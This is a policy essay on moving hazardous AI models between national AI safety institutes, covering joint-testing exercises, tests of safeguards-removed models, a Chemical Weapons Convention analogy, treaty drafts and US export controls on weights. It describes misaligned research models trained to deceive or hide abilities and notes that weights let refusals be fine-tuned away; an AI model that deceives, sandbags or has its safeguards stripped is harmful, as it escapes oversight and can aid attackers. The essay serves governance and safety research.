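# Moving hazardous AI models between national AI safety institutes

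## What the institutes test and what has crossed borders so far

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test whether advanced AI models could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and whether the developers' safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Some of the models most worth testing are dangerous to hold or run, including a few that researchers trained to misbehave so they could study the misbehaviour. When institutes in two countries want to test such a model together, either the model or access to it has to cross a border. Proposals for governing that crossing range from allowing it only between treaty members to publishing the model for everyone.

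The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. In a typical test, staff give a model a long list of questions or tasks, record the settings and score the answers. Two institutes may test the same model to split the work, or because one has native speakers or chemists that the other lacks. Scores also depend on many small choices, so the first team's mistakes may go unnoticed until a second team tests the same model, as happened in the first joint exercise.

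### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run or alter the model without the developer's help. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, at a small fraction of the original cost. It can teach a model more chemistry or train away its habit of refusing dangerous requests. The result can be a small set of changes to the model rather than a whole new one. In a common method, low-rank adaptation, the trainer freezes each original table of weights *W* and trains only a correction, the product of two thin tables *B* and *A*, so that the model runs on *W + BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67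 million numbers. With *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high, the correction holds about 262,000, or 1/256 as many. Somebody who already has *W* needs only the correction. Rules about moving dangerous models therefore have to cover small files that do nothing on their own but make a public model hazardous when combined with it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives outsiders remote access, which means they send text over a network and receive the model's reply while the weights stay on the holder's computers. The level of remote access varies. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs from those who can also examine its internal workings, and they regard inputs and outputs alone as too little for many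 rigorous audits. The holder can also end remote access, and the UK's institute lost access in 2026.

Six things can cross a border in a joint test: the full weights, a fine-tuning file, remote access, test questions, test software and results. Questions, software and results are mostly harmless to share, with exceptions. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would hold back chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test sets and details of successful attacks on safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Secrecy also keeps a test valid, since developers may train on questions that circulate widely. The company Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with the US institute, told FedScoop that it kept the data out of circulation for this reason (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through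 CAISSI partnership*). Results can also be sensitive, for example when a transcript includes a model's answer to a question about nerve agents.

### Four cases

A hazardous model artifact is a model, or a file that turns another model into one, that is dangerous to hold or run because of its capabilities or its trained misbehaviour. Institutes might want to share four sorts:

1. An unreleased frontier model with its safeguards in place. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and may have added filters, but nobody outside knows yet how well they work.
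2. The same model with its safeguards removed. Developers often call this version "helpful-only". Testers want it because a refusal hides what the model is able to do.
3. A model fine-tuned to raise a dangerous capability, for example on virology or on writing exploits, in order to estimate what an attacker could get out of it with some effort.
4. A misaligned research model built on an open-weight model. Researchers have trained it to deceive, to hide abilities or to pursue bad aims, and want others to try to detect this.

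The form of transfer matters as much as the case. An institute that receives the weights of a guarded frontier model (case 1) can fine-tune away the refusals and run the model without the developer's external filters, so in practice it has also received case 2. Remote access to the guarded model does not have that effect. With a capability-raised model (case 3) or a misaligned one (case 4), the base model may already be on public servers, and the transfer may consist only of a fine-tuning file. The misaligned model also differs from the others in its danger, since it may be no more capable than its public base model, and researchers have already published some such models.

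### The Network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The mission statement commits them to little. On testing, members "plan to work towards" common best practices, which may include joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic tests, "as appropriate", but the statement does not mention exchanging models.

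In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release on the talks, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the new name as a refocus on long-term priorities and names the UK as coordinator. The new name omits "Safety", a word the American member has also dropped. That member began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST (2026), the standards agency it belongs to, said it would continue to advocate in the Network for US interests and for "gold-standard measurement science".

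### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint tests, and Adan and colleagues, who looked for later ones up to October 2026, found none.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) | Singapore (data leakage and fraud), UK (cyber) |
| Main models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Six, all anonymous: four open-weight, two closed-weight |
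| Institutes on record as running models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |
| What moved between institutes | Code, output logs | Translated questions, a French test set, model outputs, scoring guides | Tasks and simulated tools, model outputs, scoring guides, transcripts |

For the November 2024 pilot, three teams tested Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that cannot be answered from the text, to check whether a model makes up answers. Only the US team ran a third test, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy for current models but used them because the aim was to see how three teams would approach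 the same task.

On GSM8K, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples. The teams swapped code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%. On SQuAD 2.0, the gap was wider and was not caused by a bug. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had refined its instructions, while Singapore and the UK had given basic instructions. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 82.7 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's.

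A nine-point gap would be harmless on a reading test, but on a test of how much a model helps with making a biological weapon, it could decide whether a government treats the model as hazardous. A foreign institute that received only the score could not tell whether a low result came from a weak model or a poorly written prompt. This is the best argument for joint testing in the record, and it supports sharing code and logs at least as much as sharing the model.

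All three teams could get Llama's weights from Meta's public release. The Network did not publish where each team ran them, but it listed cloud hosting, hardware and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) among the choices that can shift a score.

The February 2025 exercise, which the Network presented in Paris, kept to open-weight models and added languages. Singapore ran two models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 27B from Google, on its own testing platform, Moonshot. The questions covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full report on this strand, describes an English set of 699 questions, which institutes translated into nine other languages to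 produce over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then sent out the models' answers with a scoring guide, and each institute judged the answers in its own languages.

Japan and Australia repeated the test in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems, with nearly the same settings, to see whether the computing environment changed the answers. Disagreements between human reviewers and the automated grader, a third language model, drew the most comment. The grader differed from the reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and Adan and colleagues report the highest rates for Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). An institute without Japanese speakers would have had no reason to doubt the automated score.

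In the cyber strand, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a test set that France had built for internal use. The French set alone produced 130,000 samples, ten for each of 13,000 prompts (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). Members then read the results in Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software. Because they had agreed on prompts and software beforehand, they avoided much of the debugging they had done the previous November. France's test set is the clearest example in the three exercises of unpublished material passing from one institute to another, though it was a set of questions rather than a model.

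The largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the models' names with letters, so outsiders cannot check which ones the institutes used. In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the agents were Model A, a large closed-weight model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Model C (closed-weight) and Model D (open-weight) graded them. The cyber strand used Models E and F, both openly released.

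Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests on Moonshot. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing and impersonation, and France contributed tasks from a public benchmark. Members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools into eight languages. Agents behaved safely in about 46% of tasks with Model A and 23% with Model B. The automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and language.

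France and South Korea also ran variations of their own. France tried a different grading prompt with a model on its own machines. South Korea ran Model A five times at each temperature setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 (temperature controls how random a model's output is), and used Models C and D as graders. Institutes in two countries therefore operated the same closed-weight models. Seah and colleagues do not say how the institutes reached these models. Ordinary remote access is much the more likely explanation, since it would have been enough for everything they describe, and neither institute needed the weights to change a temperature setting.

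For the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office each ran Models E and F with the same baseline temperature, ten samples per task, and a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each institute then varied part of the setup. The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than most of the settings did. Temperature affected only one model, but the report is inconsistent about which one. Model E lost accuracy at higher temperatures according to the statistical analysis, but in the list of key findings it was Model F. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files or a blocked internet connection, turned up in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

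The United States did not take part in July 2025, but the UK, Australia and the EU ran Cybench with code that the US institute had put on a public server. Test software has turned out to be the easiest of the six things to share, and a common set-up now does part of what swapping logs did in the pilot.

The work of running the models has been shared less evenly. Adan and colleagues coded the role of every member in every exercise. The lead institutes always ran models themselves, and Singapore and the UK did so in all three exercises. Canada and Kenya are not recorded as running a model in any exercise; they translated, wrote tasks, scored and analysed. The records do not show whether the two chose this role, and Adan and colleagues caution that some runs may have gone unrecorded. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the model and lead at least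 one part of the work, because an institute that only scores another's outputs cannot repeat the test or choose its own. Following this advice adds no security risk with Llama or Gemma, but giving direct access securely is the main difficulty with a model whose safeguards have been removed.

### British and American tests of unreleased models

The UK and the US have gone further in joint testing than the Network has. Their governments signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024. Later that year, their institutes tested two models before release and published joint reports on both. The models were Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. Testers examined how well the models could help with biology, hack, and develop software and AI. For Claude, they also tried to break the safeguards. Both tests fall under case 1, an unreleased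 frontier model with its safeguards.

The work later extended to case 2. In September 2025 Anthropic described letting both institutes test its safeguards in several configurations, from full protection to none. A British government body therefore worked with an unprotected version of an American company's model, which is the closest publicly known thing to a cross-border test of a hazardous artifact.

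The companies spoke of giving access, which most naturally means that London received a network connection to the models, rather than the weights, and sent back findings about weaknesses. Apart from any safety concern, a developer has strong commercial reasons to keep unreleased weights on its own machines. Still, this reading is an inference from how closed-weight developers normally work, and it is less well supported than the equivalent statement about Llama, whose weights anyone could already download.

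### Whether hazardous weights have moved

No publicly documented exercise appears to have moved the weights of a hazardous artifact from one country's institute to another's. This is almost certain for the Network's exercises of November 2024 and February 2025, because the models were open-weight and the published methods include no fine-tuning, so no institute needed to send another a model file. It is slightly less certain for the July 2025 exercise, because two of the models were closed-weight and anonymous. But the institutes tested them with their safeguards in place, for refusals and safe handling of ordinary office-like tasks, and nothing in the report suggests that weights were handed over. The claim is least certain for the British and American tests, where the models did fall under cases 1 and 2 and only the inference about remote access supports it. None of the documented exercises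 involved a capability-raised model (case 3) or a misaligned research model (case 4).

The claim is probably true, but it is less significant than it seems. The Network avoided the problem by choosing models that anyone could obtain, or that at least two of its members could access. Members ran public tests on these models and repeatedly stressed that the results were not the main point. Their record doesn't show whether institutes could move a dangerous model safely, or whether they have considered doing so and refused. Governments may also have unpublished arrangements.

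The Network's written guidance has about the same limits. The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. That document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises outside evaluators on how to choose, set up and run existing tests, and how to find errors, when software scores the answers. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and tests of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. Those are the tests for which an institute would want one of the four cases, such as a safeguards-removed model to measure help with a weapon, or a misaligned model to find out whether testers can spot deception.

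According to its advice, evaluators may have to rework their prompts over successive runs so that a model refuses less often, in order to learn the upper limit of what it can do. With a safeguards-removed model, they could skip most of that work. Two institutes that both had the model would also know that a gap in their scores didn't come from one team's skill at getting past refusals. These advantages will create pressure to share such models between institutes. After Seoul, members said they would turn to further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

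## Transfers to treaty parties only, with advance notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets states send one another small amounts of nerve agents and toxins, because laboratories need the real substances to develop antidotes and to check that masks and detectors work. One proposal would copy these rules for hazardous AI models, so that a model could go only to another member of a treaty and both governments would have to report the transfer in advance.

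The Convention addresses much the same problem that institutes would face with a model whose safeguards have been removed. A total ban on transfers would have stopped defensive research in every country that couldn't make the substance itself, and free trade would have supplied attackers. The Convention's rules require little trust between the sending and receiving governments, because each tells a third body what is moving, where and why, and knows that the other is reporting the same shipment. A state outside the treaty can't receive these chemicals, which gives it a reason to join. The rules have applied since 1997, among members that now include China, Iran, Russia and the United States, so there is evidence that rivals will accept this kind of reporting.

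### The rules, paragraph by paragraph

Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, VX and ricin, are on the Convention's strictest list and have little or no peaceful use. A State Party is a state bound by the Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the Convention, and its permanent staff are called the Technical Secretariat.

Section B of Part VI in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the transfer rules. Paragraph 3 allows a State Party to send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another State Party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, where "protective" means defence against chemical weapons. The amounts must also satisfy paragraph 2, which limits a state to what it can justify for those purposes. A state may never hold more than one tonne of all Schedule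 1 chemicals together, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

Paragraph 4 forbids a state from passing a received item on to a third state (retransfer), even if the third state has joined the treaty. If a British laboratory receives American ricin and a French one wants some, the French laboratory has to get it from the United States or another producer.

Under paragraph 5, both states must notify the Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer, but Section B gives the Secretariat no power to refuse it. Paragraph 6 also requires a yearly declaration within 90 days after the end of the year. The declaration identifies each chemical by name, structural formula and registry number, and gives the quantity, recipient and purpose of every transfer.

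Because both governments send notices, the Secretariat can compare them. Suppose the United States reports that it is sending 1 gram of ricin to a British university for research, but the United Kingdom reports 10 grams, names a military laboratory as the recipient, or sends no notice. A missing British notice might be a clerical error, or it might mean that someone had ordered the ricin in the university's name. The Secretariat has 30 days to ask about the discrepancy before the ricin leaves. It can later compare the notices with each state's yearly declaration of what was transferred. Facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals in quantity must also declare what they produced, and inspectors visit them. However, two governments can defeat the comparisons by agreeing to lie, and a smuggler can do so by informing neither government.

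### Saxitoxin and the shellfish tests

The 30-day notice period soon interfered with a safety test. Saxitoxin is a nerve poison that certain algae produce and shellfish accumulate. The US Army studied it as a weapon in the 1950s, and the United States proposed it for the treaty's lists in 1984, according to the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014). Some negotiators thought it belonged on the less strict Schedule 2, but in 1992 the negotiators agreed on Schedule 1.

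Food inspectors also need saxitoxin. In the standard test of the 1990s, they injected mice with shellfish extract and calibrated the result with a known dose of the pure toxin. The US Food and Drug Administration has supplied the saxitoxin standard for nearly 50 years, according to NOAA's *Producing a new Reference Material for Paralytic Shellfish Toxin Monitoring*, and since 2010 has distributed it as a NIST reference material.

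OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that the Convention lengthened laboratories' wait for new standards from days to as long as six or eight weeks. More than 30 countries ran monitoring programmes, and nobody could predict when poisonous algae would bloom or how long shellfish would stay contaminated. The delays also impaired the distribution and use of portable test kits meant to let people outside laboratories check a catch. Thirteen of the scientists present signed a statement that the 30-day notice put human lives at risk, and suggested that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs.

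The seminar's report names no outbreak that a late shipment made worse, so this is evidence that delays are a risk, not that they caused deaths. The report also acknowledges that kit makers had a commercial interest in faster supply. But the standards came from American and Canadian government agencies that made no profit on them, and delivery times changed greatly.

States responded by adding paragraph 5bis, in force since 31 October 1999. It lets them transfer up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes as long as both states give notice by the time of the transfer. The exception removes only the waiting period. The recipient must still be a State Party and may not pass the toxin on, and both states must still declare the transfer at the end of the year. The 5-milligram limit is ten times the smallest dose reported to have killed an adult, which the Scientific Advisory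 Board puts at 0.5 milligrams, and one supplier shipped its standard in units of 0.36 milligrams. The drafters accepted that a few lethal doses might be transferred without a waiting period because a weapon would take far more.

Paragraph 5bis solved only part of the problem, because it covers only medical and diagnostic use and the scientists had asked for relief for research as well as health. Supplies of tritiated saxitoxin, a radioactive form that researchers use to trace the toxin, had stopped except in states that could purify their own, and some work on antidotes had stopped too. The seminar's report doesn't explain why supplies stopped, but the ban on retransfer would be enough to cause it, since a company that imported saxitoxin to make the radioactive form couldn't send the product to a third country.

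The correction was also slow, taking effect two and a half years after the Convention did, and national laws then had to follow. OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) reports that Finland was the first state to notify an amended law, which was timed to take effect on the same day as the correction. But a 2009 web archive copy of the US export rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, still required 45 days' notice for any quantity.

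Misaligned research models serve much the same purpose as the saxitoxin standard. A food inspector needs a sample of known toxicity to check that the mouse test works, and an institute that wants to detect deception needs a model it knows to be deceptive. Rules that treat these reference samples like weapons make the safety tests worse.

### One American shipment

The Convention binds states, and each state has to pass a law that makes its laboratories and companies report to it. In the United States, they report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, part of the current federal regulations published online in the eCFR, requires exporters to notify the bureau at least 45 days before shipping, or 3 days for small saxitoxin shipments. The notice goes by fax, post or courier and names the chemical,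 its quantity in grams, the planned date, the purpose and the recipient's full address. Exporters must also apply separately for an export licence. Importers have the same 45-day deadline and may buy only from a State Party.

The table covers a hypothetical transfer of one gram of ricin from an American laboratory to a British one, with export planned for 3 June 2027.

| Date | What has to happen |
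|---|---|
| 19 April 2027 | Last day for the American laboratory to notify the Commerce Department (45 days ahead) |
| 4 May 2027 | Last day for both governments to notify the Technical Secretariat (30 days ahead) |
| Before 3 June 2027 | The laboratory obtains its licence, and the Commerce Department tells it the earliest date on which it may ship |
| 3 June 2027 | The ricin leaves |
| 13 February 2028 | The laboratory's annual report is due at the Commerce Department |
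| 30 March 2028 | Both governments' yearly declarations are due at the Technical Secretariat |

The treaty's 30-day notice period has become 45 days because the Commerce Department needs time to pass the notice on. For a milligram of saxitoxin sent to a diagnostic laboratory, the first deadline would be 31 May, six weeks later.

The treaty permits the United States to send a Schedule 1 chemical to any State Party for research, and the American list of States Parties includes Iran, Russia and Syria. Washington can refuse a shipment by denying the licence. A treaty with wide membership therefore sets a minimum standard for transfers, and each government decides for itself which members it trusts enough to supply.

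### A matching rule for models

A rule for hazardous model artifacts that followed Section B as closely as possible might run:

1. A state may send a hazardous model artifact only to the safety institute of another participating state. It must hold companies on its territory to the same rule.
2. The recipient may use the artifact only to measure dangerous capabilities, to test safeguards, or to study how to detect misbehaviour.
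3. The recipient may not pass the artifact, or any model it makes from the artifact, to a third state.
4. Both states notify a common secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer. Each notice gives the file's hash, the base model, the purpose, the receiving institute and the place where the institute will store the file.
5. Notice by the time of transfer is enough for remote access, and for a misaligned research model that is no more capable than its public base model.
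6. Within 90 days of the end of each year, both states declare every transfer they made or received, and the recipient says which copies it has deleted.

Clause 1 carries over, but it has to bind companies as well as institutes. Companies develop the closed-weight models, so a rule that bound only institutes would not cover most of the models worth testing. The Convention offers a precedent, since American law puts the duty to report on the exporter, whoever that is.

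The purposes in clause 2 also suit AI models well. They would bar a recipient from training its own commercial model on the transferred model's outputs, and from giving its intelligence service a model that is good at hacking to use against real targets. They would not settle every case, because a government could describe much offensive work as measuring capability. The Convention's word "protective" is open to similar argument.

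Two-sided notice works better for files than for chemicals in one respect, because the secretariat could confirm that both notices describe the same file without ever having the file itself. Each institute would send the secretariat the file's hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. Identical files produce identical hashes, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one, so a hash would identify a model more exactly than a registry number identifies a chemical. However, if the recipient later saved the weights at lower precision, the new file would have a new hash, so the method can't track copies after the handover. That weakness matters most for clause 3, because it is doubtful that anyone could check a ban on retransfer for a file.

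Clause 3 would also affect joint tests, such as the one in July 2025 in which six institutes ran models. If one of the six had supplied a hazardous model to the other five under this clause, no recipient could have passed it along, so the supplier would have had to make five separate transfers, with ten notices in total. That is little paperwork for a test that takes months to prepare, and it would leave a record of every state that had received the model from the supplier.

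The Convention's quantity limits don't carry over to models. Capping the weight of sarin a state holds limits the harm it can do, but capping the number of copies of a model doesn't, because anyone with one copy can make more. The Convention also uses quantity to exempt minor activities. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt from declaration and inspection, and transfers of less than 5 milligrams of saxitoxin are exempt from the waiting period. The UK government's *CWC Schedule 1 licencing regime exemptions* (2025) includes a possible exemption for test plates that carry up to 100 micrograms of firmly bound ricin. A model rule needs another way to identify minor cases. Clause 5 relies on whether the recipient gets a copy and whether the model adds anything dangerous to what is already public. Quantity limits can still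 work for remote access, since the holder can count a tester's questions and stop at an agreed number.

The lists would also be harder to write. A chemist can tell from a structural formula whether a substance is on Schedule 1, but nobody can tell from a file of weights how dangerous an unreleased model is, and finding out is often the reason for the test. The rule would have to list artifacts by their history, for example unreleased frontier models, models without safeguards, and models trained on dangerous subjects, and this would include some harmless ones. Even when negotiators know exactly what a substance is, they can put it on too strict a list, as they did with saxitoxin.

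### The thirty days and the four cases

For an unreleased frontier model with its safeguards in place (case 1), the waiting period is a serious obstacle. Outside testers can work only between the end of training and the release date, and the developer decides how long that is. If it allows four weeks and both states send their notices on the first day, the 30-day wait ends two days after release. With a 45-day wait, as in American practice for chemicals, testing would start more than two weeks after release. Three months would be easier, but a 30-day wait would still use up a third of that time and a 45-day wait half.

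The states could send notice earlier, while the developer was still training the model, but the final file and its hash wouldn't exist yet. The developer might also replace the version under test with a newer one, and on a strict reading each new file would start another 30 days. A workable rule would let the states announce a named model in advance and add each version's hash at handover. These delays apply only to weights, and under clause 5 remote access to the same model could begin on the day of the notice.

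A safeguards-removed model (case 2) fits the rule best if its developer has already released the version with safeguards. A month's wait then delays no launch and does little harm compared with what a stolen copy could do. The British tests of safeguards-removed Anthropic models would have needed a notice from each government. If Britain's institute had only a network connection to the models, as seems likely, the governments could have filed the notices on the day access began.

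A fine-tuning file that raises a model's ability in virology or hacking (case 3) should get the full 30 days, however small it is. The notice should give hashes for both the file and the base model, because the file works as intended only on the model it was made for. Clause 3 has to cover "any model it makes from the artifact" because a recipient could merge the file into the base model and produce a new model that no notice describes.

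The saxitoxin exception is most useful for the misaligned research model (case 4). If the model is no more capable than a base model that anyone can download, a thief gains little from it, and a 30-day wait would delay only the institutes. For models that researchers have already published, even same-day notice would be pointless. Before using the exception, the sender should show that the training added no dangerous skill, whatever the model is labelled. A model trained both to hide its abilities and to write better exploits belongs with the capability-raised models.

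### Parties without a treaty

No AI treaty of this kind is in force, so there are no parties to send a model to, but people have drafted several. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), says it takes some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its central rule limits the computing power that states may use to develop AI. Its summary of general obligations does not mention exchanging models for testing.

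The most detailed recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as likely to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) restates the proposal. The agreement would ban large training runs and put medium-sized ones under international supervision. Its members-only rule is much like the Convention's. Where supervised work remains acceptable, "only Parties to the Agreement may carry out such activities", and only they may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The closely related *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also denies such access to non-Parties.

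Article IV of the 2025 draft states that "Inspectors may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility." But the next paragraph says that a Party "will provide checkpoints of the model to the CTB upon request". A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and the CTB is the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's equivalent of the Technical Secretariat. Giving the CTB checkpoints goes well beyond Section B, under which the Secretariat receives notices of a transfer and the chemical goes only to the recipient. It would also make the CTB's computers one of the most attractive targets for theft in the world, yet the draft says only that the body "will maintain robust security practices".

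Neither provision covers how one member's institute would send a model to another's. The draft also places few limits on making the smaller files that joint tests might involve, because a Party may carry out training below 10²² operations "without oversight or approval". By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/400 of the threshold. A state could therefore produce a misaligned or more capable model under this agreement without telling anyone. For larger projects, the technical body may authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", but either the United States or China could veto them.

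The research clause might still restrict some of this work. *Article VIII*, in the version published with the annotated draft, restricts "Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models" where these would make models more capable. The clause doesn't seem to cover using known methods to train a model to deceive, but it would probably cover a new fine-tuning technique that an institute invented to find out how much virology a model could learn. It could therefore forbid some of the research that the exception for safety evaluations is meant to protect.

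To support its opening pledge, the MIRI draft quotes Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". A treaty that applied this wording to hazardous models would stop institutes from handing them to each other for joint testing, even between treaty members. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for institutes because it allows transfers of dangerous chemicals for a stated purpose. Negotiators focused mainly on stopping superintelligence could easily overlook this difference.

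Waiting for a treaty would also take too long. Eight years passed between the American proposal to list saxitoxin and the agreement to put it on Schedule 1, and another five before the Convention took effect. According to another proposal, summarised in the forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an effective treaty would have to include both the United States and China. Requiring both countries to join is unlikely to speed up agreement.

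Most of the draft clauses don't need a treaty, though. Britain and the United States could add the purposes, the ban on retransfer and the exchange of hashes to their memorandum on joint testing. Other states could sign the same terms, and "party" would then mean a state that had signed. Looser arrangements also have a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but, as the MIRI draft notes, it accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency.

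A memorandum would be weaker than the Convention. It wouldn't oblige a company to report anything unless each government also passed a law or wrote the duty into its contracts with developers. It would also put little pressure on states that hadn't signed, since they could still get models from one another.

Somebody would also have to receive the notices. The United Kingdom coordinates the Network, but it runs models so regularly that it would often have to compare a partner's notice with its own. Canada or Kenya would be a better choice because either would probably have fewer of its own transfers to check.

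## Export licences with exemptions for allied countries

A government can act through its own export law without waiting for a treaty. It requires exporters to get a licence before they send a listed item abroad, and it exempts shipments to countries it trusts. The United States first applied this method to model weights in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The government never enforced the rule and withdrew it through a new rule released in November 2026, but the text shows in detail how export licensing would work for safety institutes.

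### How a licence works

An American exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where model weights had the code 4E091. The entry and the destination determine whether the shipment needs a licence. If it does, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for shipments that meet certain conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its officials start from a published presumption, either of approval, which means they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, or of denial, which means the applicant has to persuade them. Officials may also attach conditions to a licence, such as where the recipient must keep the item.

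Licensing lets the sending government stop a transfer, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's Secretariat can't do. It can also allow retransfer, which the Convention bans. American law treats the second shipment as a "reexport" that needs the same permission as the first, so a British institute holding an American model could send it to France if American rules allowed a shipment to France. The drawback is that one government writes the list alone, and no outside body learns what has moved.

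American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Without an exemption, a Kenyan engineer in San Francisco could not open a file of controlled weights until her employer had a licence.

### The argument for controlling weights

The Bureau's main argument was that a single leak is permanent. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights once could keep all of the model's capabilities for good and pass copies to others, whereas chip smugglers have to keep smuggling. Chip controls also increase a state's incentive to steal a frontier model, because it can't train its own without thousands of advanced chips.

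The Bureau held that some risk of theft remained even when a vetted recipient was in an allied country with strong export controls. It therefore required a licence for every destination but gave allied countries an exception with security conditions. This reasoning applies to a safety institute as much as to a company.

The rule placed no new restrictions on remote access. The Bureau wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting people around the world keep using the models through applications and network connections. This was probably the most important choice in the rule for the Network, because any member's institute could have tested the most capable American model remotely without a licence under the rule, if the developer agreed.

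### What 4E091 covered

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of advanced AI models, meaning any values a model learns in training. A model counted as advanced if its training, including later fine-tuning, had taken 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations). The Bureau used operations to estimate ability because models generally improve with more computing power, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because models trained with fewer operations were already on servers around the world.

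According to a law firm's summary of the rule on the legal news site Mondaq (2025), the Bureau did not believe any existing model had reached the threshold. If that is right, the entry would not have covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1, which the British and American institutes had tested in the months before.

The entry did not cover published weights of any size. The Bureau judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because small research groups use them to study safety. It knew of no open-weight model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

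A closed-weight model was also outside the entry if it was weaker than the best open-weight model. To apply this test, an exporter would estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that matches the best open-weight model on a set of common benchmarks. If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations was exempt, even though it exceeded the original threshold. The exporter could make this judgement itself, with guidance from the Bureau or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The US institute would therefore have helped decide which models its foreign partners could receive freely.

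The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. This is convincing for general-purpose models, but not for a model that a developer has fine-tuned on virology or hacking. Such a model could score below the best open model on common benchmarks and still be better than any other at designing a pathogen. It would still have been exempt, because the test compared operations and general ability.

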